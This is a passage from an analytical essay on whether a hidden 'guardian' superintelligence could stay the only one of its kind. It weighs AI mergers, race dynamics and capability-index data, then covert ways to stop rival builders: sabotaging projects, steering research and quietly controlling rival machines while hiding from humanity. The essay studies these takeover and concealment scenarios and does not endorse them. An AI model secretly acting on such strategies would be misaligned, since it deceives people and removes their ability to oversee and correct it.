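Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested a much simpler form of inspection. They gave language models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers replaced the programs' revealing names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. In another experiment, agents wrote programs to play each other and could read their opponents' code from the previous round. Agents instructed to deceive wrote feints, but these didn't help them outscore their opponents by much.

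Newer models would probably predict more accurately. But these programs were short and not designed to fool an inspector, and the prediction covered only ten rounds against the easiest possible opponent. A superintelligence deciding whether to give up its independence would want to know what a far more complicated machine would do indefinitely, under conditions neither had seen.

Dai suggested that minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals could all adopt the same combined utility function if a trusted third party verified the change. But he noticed that the process might stop when two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Agreements could thus reduce a hundred defectors to two without producing a singleton.

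The verifier might also need to be extremely powerful. Leskelä discusses an arbitrator with far more computing power than the AIs it examines, and doubts that even this would always be enough. Researchers still cannot fully explain the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, although their own brains have about 86 billion. Her arbitrator would only check commitments and probably have no other goals. But an independent machine much more capable than all the others would be close to the singleton that the merger was supposed to create.

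### When rational machines should refuse

Even if two AIs could verify everything, they might have good reasons not to merge. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written two months after Dai's original proposal, gives two examples. In one, an AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe to become paperclips, while another wants at least 60% to become staples. Neither gets anything from a smaller share. A successor that valued both goals equally would pursue whichever was even slightly more likely to succeed and abandon the other. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

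The two AIs could toss a coin before building the successor and give it only the winner's goal. But the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it, as Clifton points out about lotteries between countries. The AIs would have to give up control of their resources before the toss, which again requires something they both trust.

In Dai's other example, two AIs want the same thing but have different beliefs. They find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so it would spend the dollar on the safe. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from trying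 either one, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs therefore prefer to stay separate.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) examines the same difficulty in an AI that two parties own jointly. The paper shows that when the owners start with different beliefs, any efficient policy must follow a rule in which the priority of each owner's wishes shifts over time, so the best compromise is generally not a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions. According to the paper, the parties are also more likely to give up and act separately if the bargaining is too difficult. Dai's examples therefore rule out the simple weighted sum that made merging look easy, though not every kind of merger.

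Someone could reply that AIs would change their goals to become better partners. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that starts out wanting only paperclips. It gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes because they will then let it make more paperclips, and it makes its utility function easier to understand. Later it meets other superintelligences, which form coalitions that fight each other. Because each concession brings a slight advantage, the AI ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of the total weight.

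A guardian's commitment to humanity could shrink in the same way. If it merged five times, each time giving half the weight to its partner's goals, its original goal would end up with about 3% of the weight. That might be enough if protecting one planet took very little of the network's resources, but it might not be if the other members wanted something from Earth. Mergers could eliminate the rogues and leave a united power that no longer cared much about the rule.

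Human control is another obstacle to merging. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that an AI that let humans shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that did not. The guardian would therefore find it hardest to merge with a rival whose builders still controlled it. The guardian would also have to reveal itself to the other AI in order to merge. If the negotiations failed, or if the other AI's human builders were watching, the guardian would cause the kind of breach it was trying to prevent.

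### One large risk for many smaller ones

A guardian that became and remained the only power in its domain could still fail. If each party has a 1% chance of failing, replacing a hundred independent civilizations with one guardian reduces the chance of at least one failure from about 63% to 1%. On these figures the guardian is far safer, unless its failure would also be far more harmful.

Let g be the guardian's chance of failure. If every defection in the zoo led to a breach, and further defections after the first did no extra harm, the two arrangements would have the same expected harm when the guardian's failure was

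[1 − (1 − p)^n] / g

times as harmful as a breach of the zoo. For a hundred civilizations, with p and g both at 1%, this is about 63. The guardian is the worse choice if its failure would do more than about 63 times as much harm. The next table keeps p at 1% and varies the other numbers.

| Guardian's chance of failure | 10 civilizations | 100 civilizations | 10,000 civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
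| 0.1% | 96 | 634 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 6.3 | 10 |

The break-even value is at most 1 divided by g, because the chance of a breach is at most 100%. So if the guardian's failure would be more than a hundred times as bad as a breach, a 1% chance of failure is too high, however many civilizations the guardian replaces.

How much worse a guardian's failure would be than a breach of the zoo depends on what the breach does. If humans only learn that they have neighbours and have to live with the shock, a guardian that destroys humanity could easily be thousands of times worse. If the guardian's failure would destroy everything of value, the break-even ratio of 63 corresponds to a breach that destroys about 1.6% of it. But a breach might also bring conquerors, in which case the two failures could be equally bad and the guardian would be a much better choice.

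Guardians can also fail in ways that do little damage. Suppose the 1% chance of failure consists of a 0.9% chance that humans discover the guardian, which is no worse than discovering aliens, and a 0.1% chance that it turns against them. The zoo would then be preferable only if the guardian's hostility were more than about 625 times as harmful as a breach. But if the zoo's members intercepted 99% of defectors, the chance of a breach would already be only 1%, and the guardian would have no advantage.

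The risk of failure also accumulates over time for a single agent. A guardian with a constant 1% chance of failing in each century has a 63% chance of failing within ten thousand years. Reducing the number of agents to one therefore helps a great deal if the rule must last for a few centuries, but much less if it must last indefinitely.

Nobody knows the real probabilities or harms. The calculation also leaves out disasters, such as nuclear war, that a working guardian would prevent and that curious zookeepers might only watch. So it can't show which arrangement is better, but it does show that a lower chance of failure doesn't by itself make an arrangement better.

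### Secrecy and protection

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, compares one superintelligence with many by supposing that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI were in charge, humanity would have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about 10% would be on humanity's side, and this minority might protect humans. The paper tentatively concludes that many superintelligences would be safer than one, though the opposite could be true if the AIs fought persistently, since humans might die as bystanders.

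This is compatible with the compliance argument, in which adding agents makes everything worse, because the two arguments are about different tasks. Keeping a secret requires every agent that knows it to stay silent, while protecting someone may require only one agent, or a sufficiently strong group, that is willing and able to help. Suppose each AI independently has a 90% chance of behaving well, and that one good AI can protect humanity from the rest. With a single AI, the chances of secrecy and protection are both 90%. With three, the chance that all of them keep the secret falls to 73%, while the chance that at least one protects humanity rises to 99.9%.

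A hidden guardian is supposed to provide both secrecy and protection, but a single agent is best for secrecy, while several may be better for protection. Having several agents helps protection only if they are independent of each other, just as it hurt secrecy in the zoo only if they were independent. If all the AIs shared a design flaw, adding more of them would give no extra protection.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligence and many "a real dilemma". Several AIs serving different owners might cooperate, and might even agree on a common utility function, but their interactions are so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help humans. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) addresses the related objection that having many actors multiplies the points of failure and makes oversight harder. It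 concedes that decentralization guarantees nothing, but argues that it is unfair to compare a well-designed single system with a poorly understood group. If the single system's values are subtly wrong, or conditions change beyond what its training prepared it for, there is no backup and no independent check.

### Nobody outside to correct it

Bostrom had the same worry about a singleton, writing that "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, new technologies may reach it from abroad, and its more successful neighbours may inspire reform. None of this can help if one bad ruler governs the whole world.

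A secret ruler removes even more of these corrections. People cannot reform or emigrate from a regime they don't know exists. If a guardian wrongly decided that some branch of medicine was too dangerous and quietly made its experiments fail, scientists would probably conclude that the idea was mistaken, and they would have no better-governed planet to compare their results with.

In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point about dictatorships. He argued that a totalitarian state needs successors who share its beliefs if it is to last, but while it has freer rivals, it must expose potential successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore feared movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals, and any technology that solved the problem of succession. A machine that never died would not need a successor, and as a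 singleton it would have no rivals, so it would escape both of the pressures that Caplan expected to bring such a regime down.

Competence doesn't make this less worrying. *Beware Competent World Govt*, another post from Hanson's blog, describes earlier fears that a world government might rot, commit civilizational suicide or prevent humans from colonizing the universe. It then describes a worse possibility, a competent government with bad values. A singleton is competent by definition, since it must be able to defeat every challenge, including challenges from people who are right to oppose it.

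A guardian could also begin with good values and lose them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's work on how effective institutions become rigid or fall under the control of special interests. Such decay is hard to see from inside an institution. The paper argues that superior intelligence would not solve the problem if a superintelligence's own goals decayed, because it would judge itself by those goals. The paper considers institutions with many independent centres of authority the strongest structural protection against failures that affect everything at once, but admits that they fit poorly with rule by a single superintelligence.

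The case for strong central institutions is that their absence can be even worse. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that the world needs a "global forebrain" to foresee dangers and respond to them. It also claims that critics notice only the harm governments visibly do, and that Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than having no government does. Even if that comparison is right, it supports central power in general more than it supports hidden power, because citizens can criticize an open institution and its officials can learn from the criticism.

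Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies and regional diversity within its domain. A guardian could intervene only against the gravest dangers and otherwise let countries try different laws and economies. Countries could learn from each other's failed experiments, which would prevent many of the mistakes that a uniform world might make. This diversity would do much less to prevent the guardian's own mistakes, because all the countries would live under the same guardian and none would know to watch it.

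To get an independent check on itself, the guardian would have to divide its authority among parts that could overrule it. Such parts might notice when its values began to drift. But any part independent enough to correct the guardian might also be able to expose it.

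## Whether one superintelligence could remain the only one

A guardian that starts as the only superintelligence could have an equal a few months later. A rival builder is any person, company or state able to create a second superintelligence that the guardian does not control. Rival builders threaten the guardian much as rogue civilizations threaten the zoo, but they can do so unintentionally. Engineers who have never heard of a guardian could break its rule by finishing their project. Their machine might then detect the guardian and tell people about it, or start steering human affairs itself.

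### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* asks whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. His answer depends on whether the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes this as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with such an advantage could decline to use it, in which case no singleton would form.

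Members of the reading group disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and had good air defences. A third pointed out that a government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of its own destruction, while a machine might accept it. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to turn such an advantage into a singleton.

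Raw ability is not enough to make an AI dominant. KatjaGrace notes that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without dominating anything, because different owners might direct them towards different ends. But a guardian may need less than world domination to stop its rivals. It has to find and obstruct a limited number of projects, and it could do that while being weaker than the world's armies, as long as nobody knew there was anything to attack.

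### The race between two times

Let D be the time the first superintelligence needs before it can stop others from building a second. It may have to copy itself to more computers, find out who else is close, and get into a position to interfere with them. If rivals arrive independently at an average rate of r, the chance that none arrives within D is

e^(−rD).

This is the same calculation as for civilizations that defect at a constant rate. If we divide D into many short intervals, the chance of no arrival in each is 1 minus r times its length. The product of these chances approaches e^(−rD) as the intervals get shorter.

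Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has measured r. A rough substitute is how often one AI developer overtakes another. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its March 2023 release, and no later model in Epoch's comparison led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

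That count includes companies beating their own records, which doesn't show a rival overtaking the leader. In Epoch's 2026 list, the record passed to a different developer about eleven times between February 2024 and June 2026, or 0.4 times a month. The table uses this rate, half of it and twice it.

| Time the first system needs (D) | 0.2 rivals a month | 0.4 rivals a month | 0.8 rivals a month |
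|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| One month | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| Three months | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| Six months | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| One year | 9% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

At the middle rate, the first system has about a two-in-three chance of remaining the only one for one month and about a one-in-ten chance for six months. It would have to be ready within about four days to have a 95% chance of still being the only one.

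These numbers are only an illustration, because leading a capability index is not the same as building a superintelligence. A developer can take the lead by a fraction of a point. In one edition of Epoch's list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Globaia, which republishes the scores, explains that Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, so the number of times the lead has passed between developers is ten or eleven, depending on the edition. If a superintelligence requires an insight that most companies never have, rivals could be much rarer than assumed in the table.

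Rival superintelligences could also be more common. A rival can become the second superintelligence without overtaking the first, and developers sometimes reach similar capabilities at the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores only 0.3 points apart. Developers also learn from each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so the idea that produced the first superintelligence might produce several more soon afterwards. Several arrivals just after the first would be worse for the guardian than the steady rate in the formula.

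The rate has probably changed already. At 0.4 changes a month, a lead as long as GPT-4's would have had less than a 1% chance, which suggests OpenAI had fewer serious competitors in 2023. Competition continued after June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but Globaia's chart shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on top by November.

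### Why potential builders multiply

The number of potential builders grows partly because a given level of AI capability becomes cheaper to reach. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how software improvements, such as better filtering of the training data, reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If the cost falls threefold every year, a project that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1.4 million in six years.

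Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects others that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which includes only models that set a new record for the least computation used to reach a given level. Its average depends partly on subjective weights for the different levels.

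| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time for a billion-dollar project to cost a million |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 5.5 years |
| All stages of training, later estimate | 10-fold | 3 years |
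| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The first two rows both come from research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most recent improvements help large projects more than small ones. A small rival might therefore have to wait much longer than the usual threefold figure suggests, and some of the best methods might be useless to it until it had more computers.

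The calculation also assumes that the whole billion dollars goes to computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If those salaries never fell, a billion-dollar project would still cost more than $333 million, however cheap computing became. But OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. A later developer who knew which experiments had worked could skip many of the others, so a second superintelligence might cost much less than the first even if the technology did not improve.

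The leading companies are spending far more than a billion dollars. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the first superintelligence cost $40 billion and the price fell by two-thirds each year, it would reach $1 billion in about 3.4 years and $1 million in nearly ten. Wealthy companies and governments would become potential rivals long before private individuals did.

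Some builders could start with an open-weight model instead of training their own. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

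Newer estimates of the gap are somewhat longer but based on narrower tests. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that a British government institute had put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. It also noted that users can remove open models' guardrails. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

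If superintelligence followed the same pattern, thousands of people could run an equivalent of the guardian's original version after four to seven months. It might not, because companies could decide that such a model was too dangerous to publish, or governments could forbid it. Running a superintelligence might also require more hardware than most people have. But publishing one such model would be enough to add many rivals at once, and nobody could reliably recall all the copies.

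Theft could shorten the delay further. Bostrom thought that even a group that closely monitored the leading project might need months to switch to the leader's approach. A member of the reading group asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the government might take time to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. These obstacles would delay a rival, but probably not permanently.

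### The race model

Having more builders also affects how safe the first superintelligence is likely to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

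The winner values success at 1, and everyone values a disaster at 0. The losers value another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

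s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Twice as many teams, or twice as much enmity, halves the level of safety.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, calculated with the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
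| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in the race, and a leader that sees another team close behind becomes less careful.

Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four opponents than one. At low enmity, public information can also be safer than private information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if everyone's capability is public and 56% if each team knows only its own. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than it is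 with public or private information.

The model assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing second is worthless except for the satisfaction of seeing someone else succeed, so it doesn't show whether a monopoly would last. If builders expected several superintelligences to coexist, they would have less reason to skimp on safety. If they believed the race was winner-takes-all, the winner might be a machine whose builders had skipped the work of making it trustworthy, and its speed in stopping rivals would not make it safe.

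### Whether a small lead grows

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Robin Hanson debated whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. This became known as the Foom debate, after a slang word for such a sudden rise. According to KatjaGrace, Hanson thought the answer depended on whether AI still had any great architectural innovations to discover, and he doubted that it did. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and he thought most large systems depend more on getting many details right. If he was right, a leader's advantage would consist of thousands of small improvements, which rivals could make too.

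Bostrom has a mathematical reason for thinking that a close second could end up far behind. Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, but four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If growth slows, that ratio falls. But if growth speeds up as capability increases, the ratio rises.

For example, suppose capability equals 1 divided by the time left until a date when the formula reaches infinity. A year before the leader reaches that date, it is 1.3 times as capable as a follower four months behind. A month before, it is five times as capable, and a day before, about 120 times. Real machines cannot become infinitely capable, so the formula must eventually fail, but the leader might gain a decisive advantage before it does.

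Cunningham and colleagues investigated whether AI progress is accelerating in this way. They call the acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without more human researchers or more computing power. An AI helps discover better training methods, which produce a more capable AI that discovers further methods. But discoveries also tend to get harder, so the acceleration continues only if the gains in capability outweigh the added difficulty.

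They measure the loop by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return on research, or how fast training becomes more efficient relative to the growth of research effort, which they estimate at about 1. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. The third is how much capability rises when training becomes more efficient, which they estimate at about 6.5 on a scale where one ECI point corresponds to one unit of growth. The product has to exceed 1, so the second quantity must exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

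To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 ECI points between early 2025 and May 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

This is evidence that a runaway lead had not begun, though they call the calculation rough. They had almost no direct evidence about the second quantity, and they estimated the return on research from figures that predate AI doing much of the research. They also think the response is increasing, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

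An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training has two equally costly steps and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve, and progress would stall until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely. Even a temporary lead from a spurt might be enough for the guardian. If D is one month, the leader needs to be ahead only long enough to start stopping its rivals.

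Some writers think one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* rejects the view that this couldn't happen because AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing technology, and coalitions forming against whoever leads. One possible reason a leader could gain such an advantage is that a lead of the same length contains more progress when research is faster. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of progress at the old speed. But the follower's research would also speed up, so the lead might shrink to a few months unless the leader kept its methods secret.

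Equal technology may not produce equal power, either. *Decisive Economic Advantage* considers whether an early lead could compound economically. A company that reached the market first might use its revenue to buy more computers, which would help it build the next model, even after others had matched the previous one. The essay treats this as a separate question from whether rivals can catch up technically. Many people concluded that they always would after January 2025, when the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

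A hidden guardian would have difficulty using this economic advantage, because selling its abilities openly would reveal them. It would have to earn money through businesses whose success seemed to have other explanations, or use computers that someone else had paid for.

### Why several powers might last

In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate everyone else. The group usually sells or leases its invention, which is more useful when more people use it. Even in wartime, alliances share technology until only a handful of competing factions remain. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was possible but unlikely.

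AI companies have grown much larger since Christiano wrote this in 2014. A 10,000-fold increase would turn a billion-dollar budget into $10 trillion. A company starting from Anthropic's $40 billion a year would need only a 250-fold increase to reach the same level. That makes domination by one project easier to imagine, although several companies now have large budgets, and each would start from a stronger position against the others.

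A member of the reading group objected that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world, because it could concentrate on a crucial part of it, such as the armed forces, or steal what others produced. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else successfully. He acknowledged that a sudden jump in ability could change this, especially if the world was unprepared.

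Limited computing power may also keep several builders in the race. If progress depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, a leader with good ideas still has to wait for computers to test them, while its rivals run experiments on their own machines. Cunningham and colleagues list this constraint among the best reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. A leader could escape it by taking control of its rivals' computers, but a leader able to do that would already have much of the power it was trying to acquire.

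The followers may also catch up over time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that any power-seeking AI with broad human-like abilities will improve itself if it can, so every survivor will eventually become superintelligent. If there is a limit to how intelligent a machine can become, a second machine that survived long enough could approach the first one's level. A guardian that tolerated weaker machines because they were not yet dangerous would have to be sure it would notice if they improved.

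### Forming a monopoly and keeping it

For a monopoly to form, the first superintelligence has to become able to stop rivals before another one arrives. If builders are as close together as today's AI companies, then on present evidence it would have weeks or less, unless its capabilities grew so suddenly that even a project a few weeks behind would no longer matter. It also has to act as a single agent and want the monopoly. Finally, it has to establish the monopoly before anyone else takes control of the system. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor or seize projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, so the first system might start out under a government's control.

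Keeping the monopoly is a different problem, because the guardian has to stop every later builder too. Suppose there are on average r serious attempts a year, and each has a chance f of getting past the guardian. The chance that none succeeds in T years is e^(−rfT). With five attempts a year and a 1% chance of each getting through, the guardian would have less than a 1% chance of remaining alone for a century. To have a 90% chance, it would need to stop all but about one attempt in 5,000.

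If falling costs doubled the number of attempts every decade, there would be about 74,000 in that century, and the guardian could miss only about one in 700,000. But the guardian might also become better at stopping them. Its monopoly is likely to last forever only if the yearly risk, rf, keeps falling fast enough that the total over all future years stays small. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and fell by 1% of its value every year, the total would be about 10%, and the guardian would have roughly a 90% chance of never losing its monopoly.

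Secrecy makes both r and f harder to reduce. An openly dominant superintelligence could discourage people from competing with it, but a secret guardian would not, because builders would still think they could be first. Projects that stayed small and secret from the start would be the hardest for the guardian to trace, as Bostrom observed of human authorities, and falling costs would make such projects more common.

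The guardian would also be easier to expose than to overthrow. A second superintelligence might be a thousand times weaker, with no hope of overthrowing it, and still be clever enough to notice the guardian's interference and explain the evidence to its own builders.

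## Stopping rivals without being seen

Zookeepers can warn potential defectors to stay away without the protected society hearing about it, because the defectors come from outside that society. But the people who might build a rival to a guardian superintelligence are among those it is hiding from. If it told every AI developer not to build another superintelligence, it would reveal its own existence to humanity.

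### Marking the zoo

In January 2024, Paul Gilster discussed the zookeepers' side of this problem in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time*, responding to the science fiction writer James Cambias. A few days earlier, Cambias had argued in *The Zoo Hypothesis* that a zoo must be clearly marked to outsiders. Shooting at approaching starships would be a very clumsy warning, and a civilization that controlled many star systems might shoot back. Cambias therefore expects beacons all around the zoo, with a range of perhaps tens of light-years, so that ships have time to turn away.

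The keepers might be able to hide these beacons from the people inside, for example by aiming them outward. But Cambias thinks they could not hide the beacons of other zoos. He expects each zoo to contain only one planet with life, since otherwise the inhabitants of one planet could settle the others. There might therefore be a great many zoos. Beacons on the near side of a neighbouring zoo would point towards Earth, so humans should be able to see them.

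This objection weakens with distance. A beacon designed to be read from 30 light-years away would look about 1,100 times fainter from 1,000 light-years, and humans might easily miss it. Keepers who knew where the other spacefaring civilizations lived could also warn each of them privately, because those civilizations live far from humans. A guardian cannot limit its warning to the people who might start dangerous projects, because someone who will start one next year may not have thought of it yet and reads the same news as everyone else.

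### Why a secret threat does not deter

The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop deterrence theory during the Cold War, described deterrence as influencing other people's choices by influencing what they expect one to do. A threat therefore can't deter people who haven't heard of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the same principle to AI. They propose that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and write that this works only if each side's readiness to carry out the sabotage is common knowledge.

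MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critique of that proposal, lists seven conditions for deterrence. A guardian might satisfy some of them easily. It could draw a line that anyone building a superintelligence would have to cross, and it might be very good at noticing when someone crosses it. But it cannot tell builders about the line, or convince them that it is able and willing to respond, without revealing itself. To stay hidden, it has to stop them directly instead of deterring them.

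Prevention is much more work than deterrence. Suppose 100 companies would like to build a superintelligence, and a public threat discourages 95 of them. If the enforcer has a 1% chance of missing each of the remaining five, the chance that at least one gets through is 4.9%. A hidden enforcer has to stop all 100, and with the same 1% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

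Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could tell who was responsible. If governments were already threatening one another's projects, a guardian's interference might look like theirs, and builders might give up without suspecting a guardian. But this would work only if the builders expected sabotage from someone. If they blamed their failures on bad engineering, they would fix the engineering and try again. And if states blamed each other for the guardian's attacks, the guardian might cause the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

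Even an enforcer that everyone knew about could not rely on threats alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers technologies so destructive that one person could use them to devastate civilization. He thinks there will always be a few people who would do so even if they were certain to be caught, so someone has to stop them before they act. Most AI builders are not like this, but one convinced that only a new superintelligence could save the world might be just as hard to deter.

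### What each kind of prevention costs

A guardian's earliest option is to steer research away from superintelligence before anyone begins a project, perhaps by making other fields more attractive or helping safer approaches succeed first. Bostrom recommends a similar public policy, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. A hidden guardian could do this with little risk of being noticed, because people rarely investigate why research was never done. But it would interfere a great deal, since it would have to shape the work of thousands of people who might never have built anything dangerous, long before it could know which of them would.

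Changing what people want would be another form of redirection, but Bostrom doubts that it would achieve much against threats that need only a few willing people. He suggests that halving the number of people who would misuse a very destructive technology might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. If the number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, there is only about a one-in-twenty chance that halving the supply would bring it below the number needed. He thinks changing motives could help more while only a small group has the necessary skills and equipment, as might be true of the first companies able to build a superintelligence.

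Covert disruption would come later, after a project had started. It interferes with fewer people than redirecting a whole field does, but it leaves behind a failed project and a team that wants to know why it failed. It may also have to be repeated. *Refining MAIM* points out that developers can restart from an earlier saved version, and that even the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the paper describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. A superintelligence would presumably be a better saboteur than any government, but unless it could end a project permanently, it would have to risk discovery repeatedly.

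A guardian could also let a rival project finish, while making sure that the resulting machine was under its control or lacked the abilities that would make it a rival. The builders would think they had succeeded and would have no failure to investigate, although they might eventually notice something odd because they would study the machine every day. This would be the deepest form of interference, because people would ask the machine for advice about medicine, war and government, believing that humans alone had built it, and the guardian could influence the answers.

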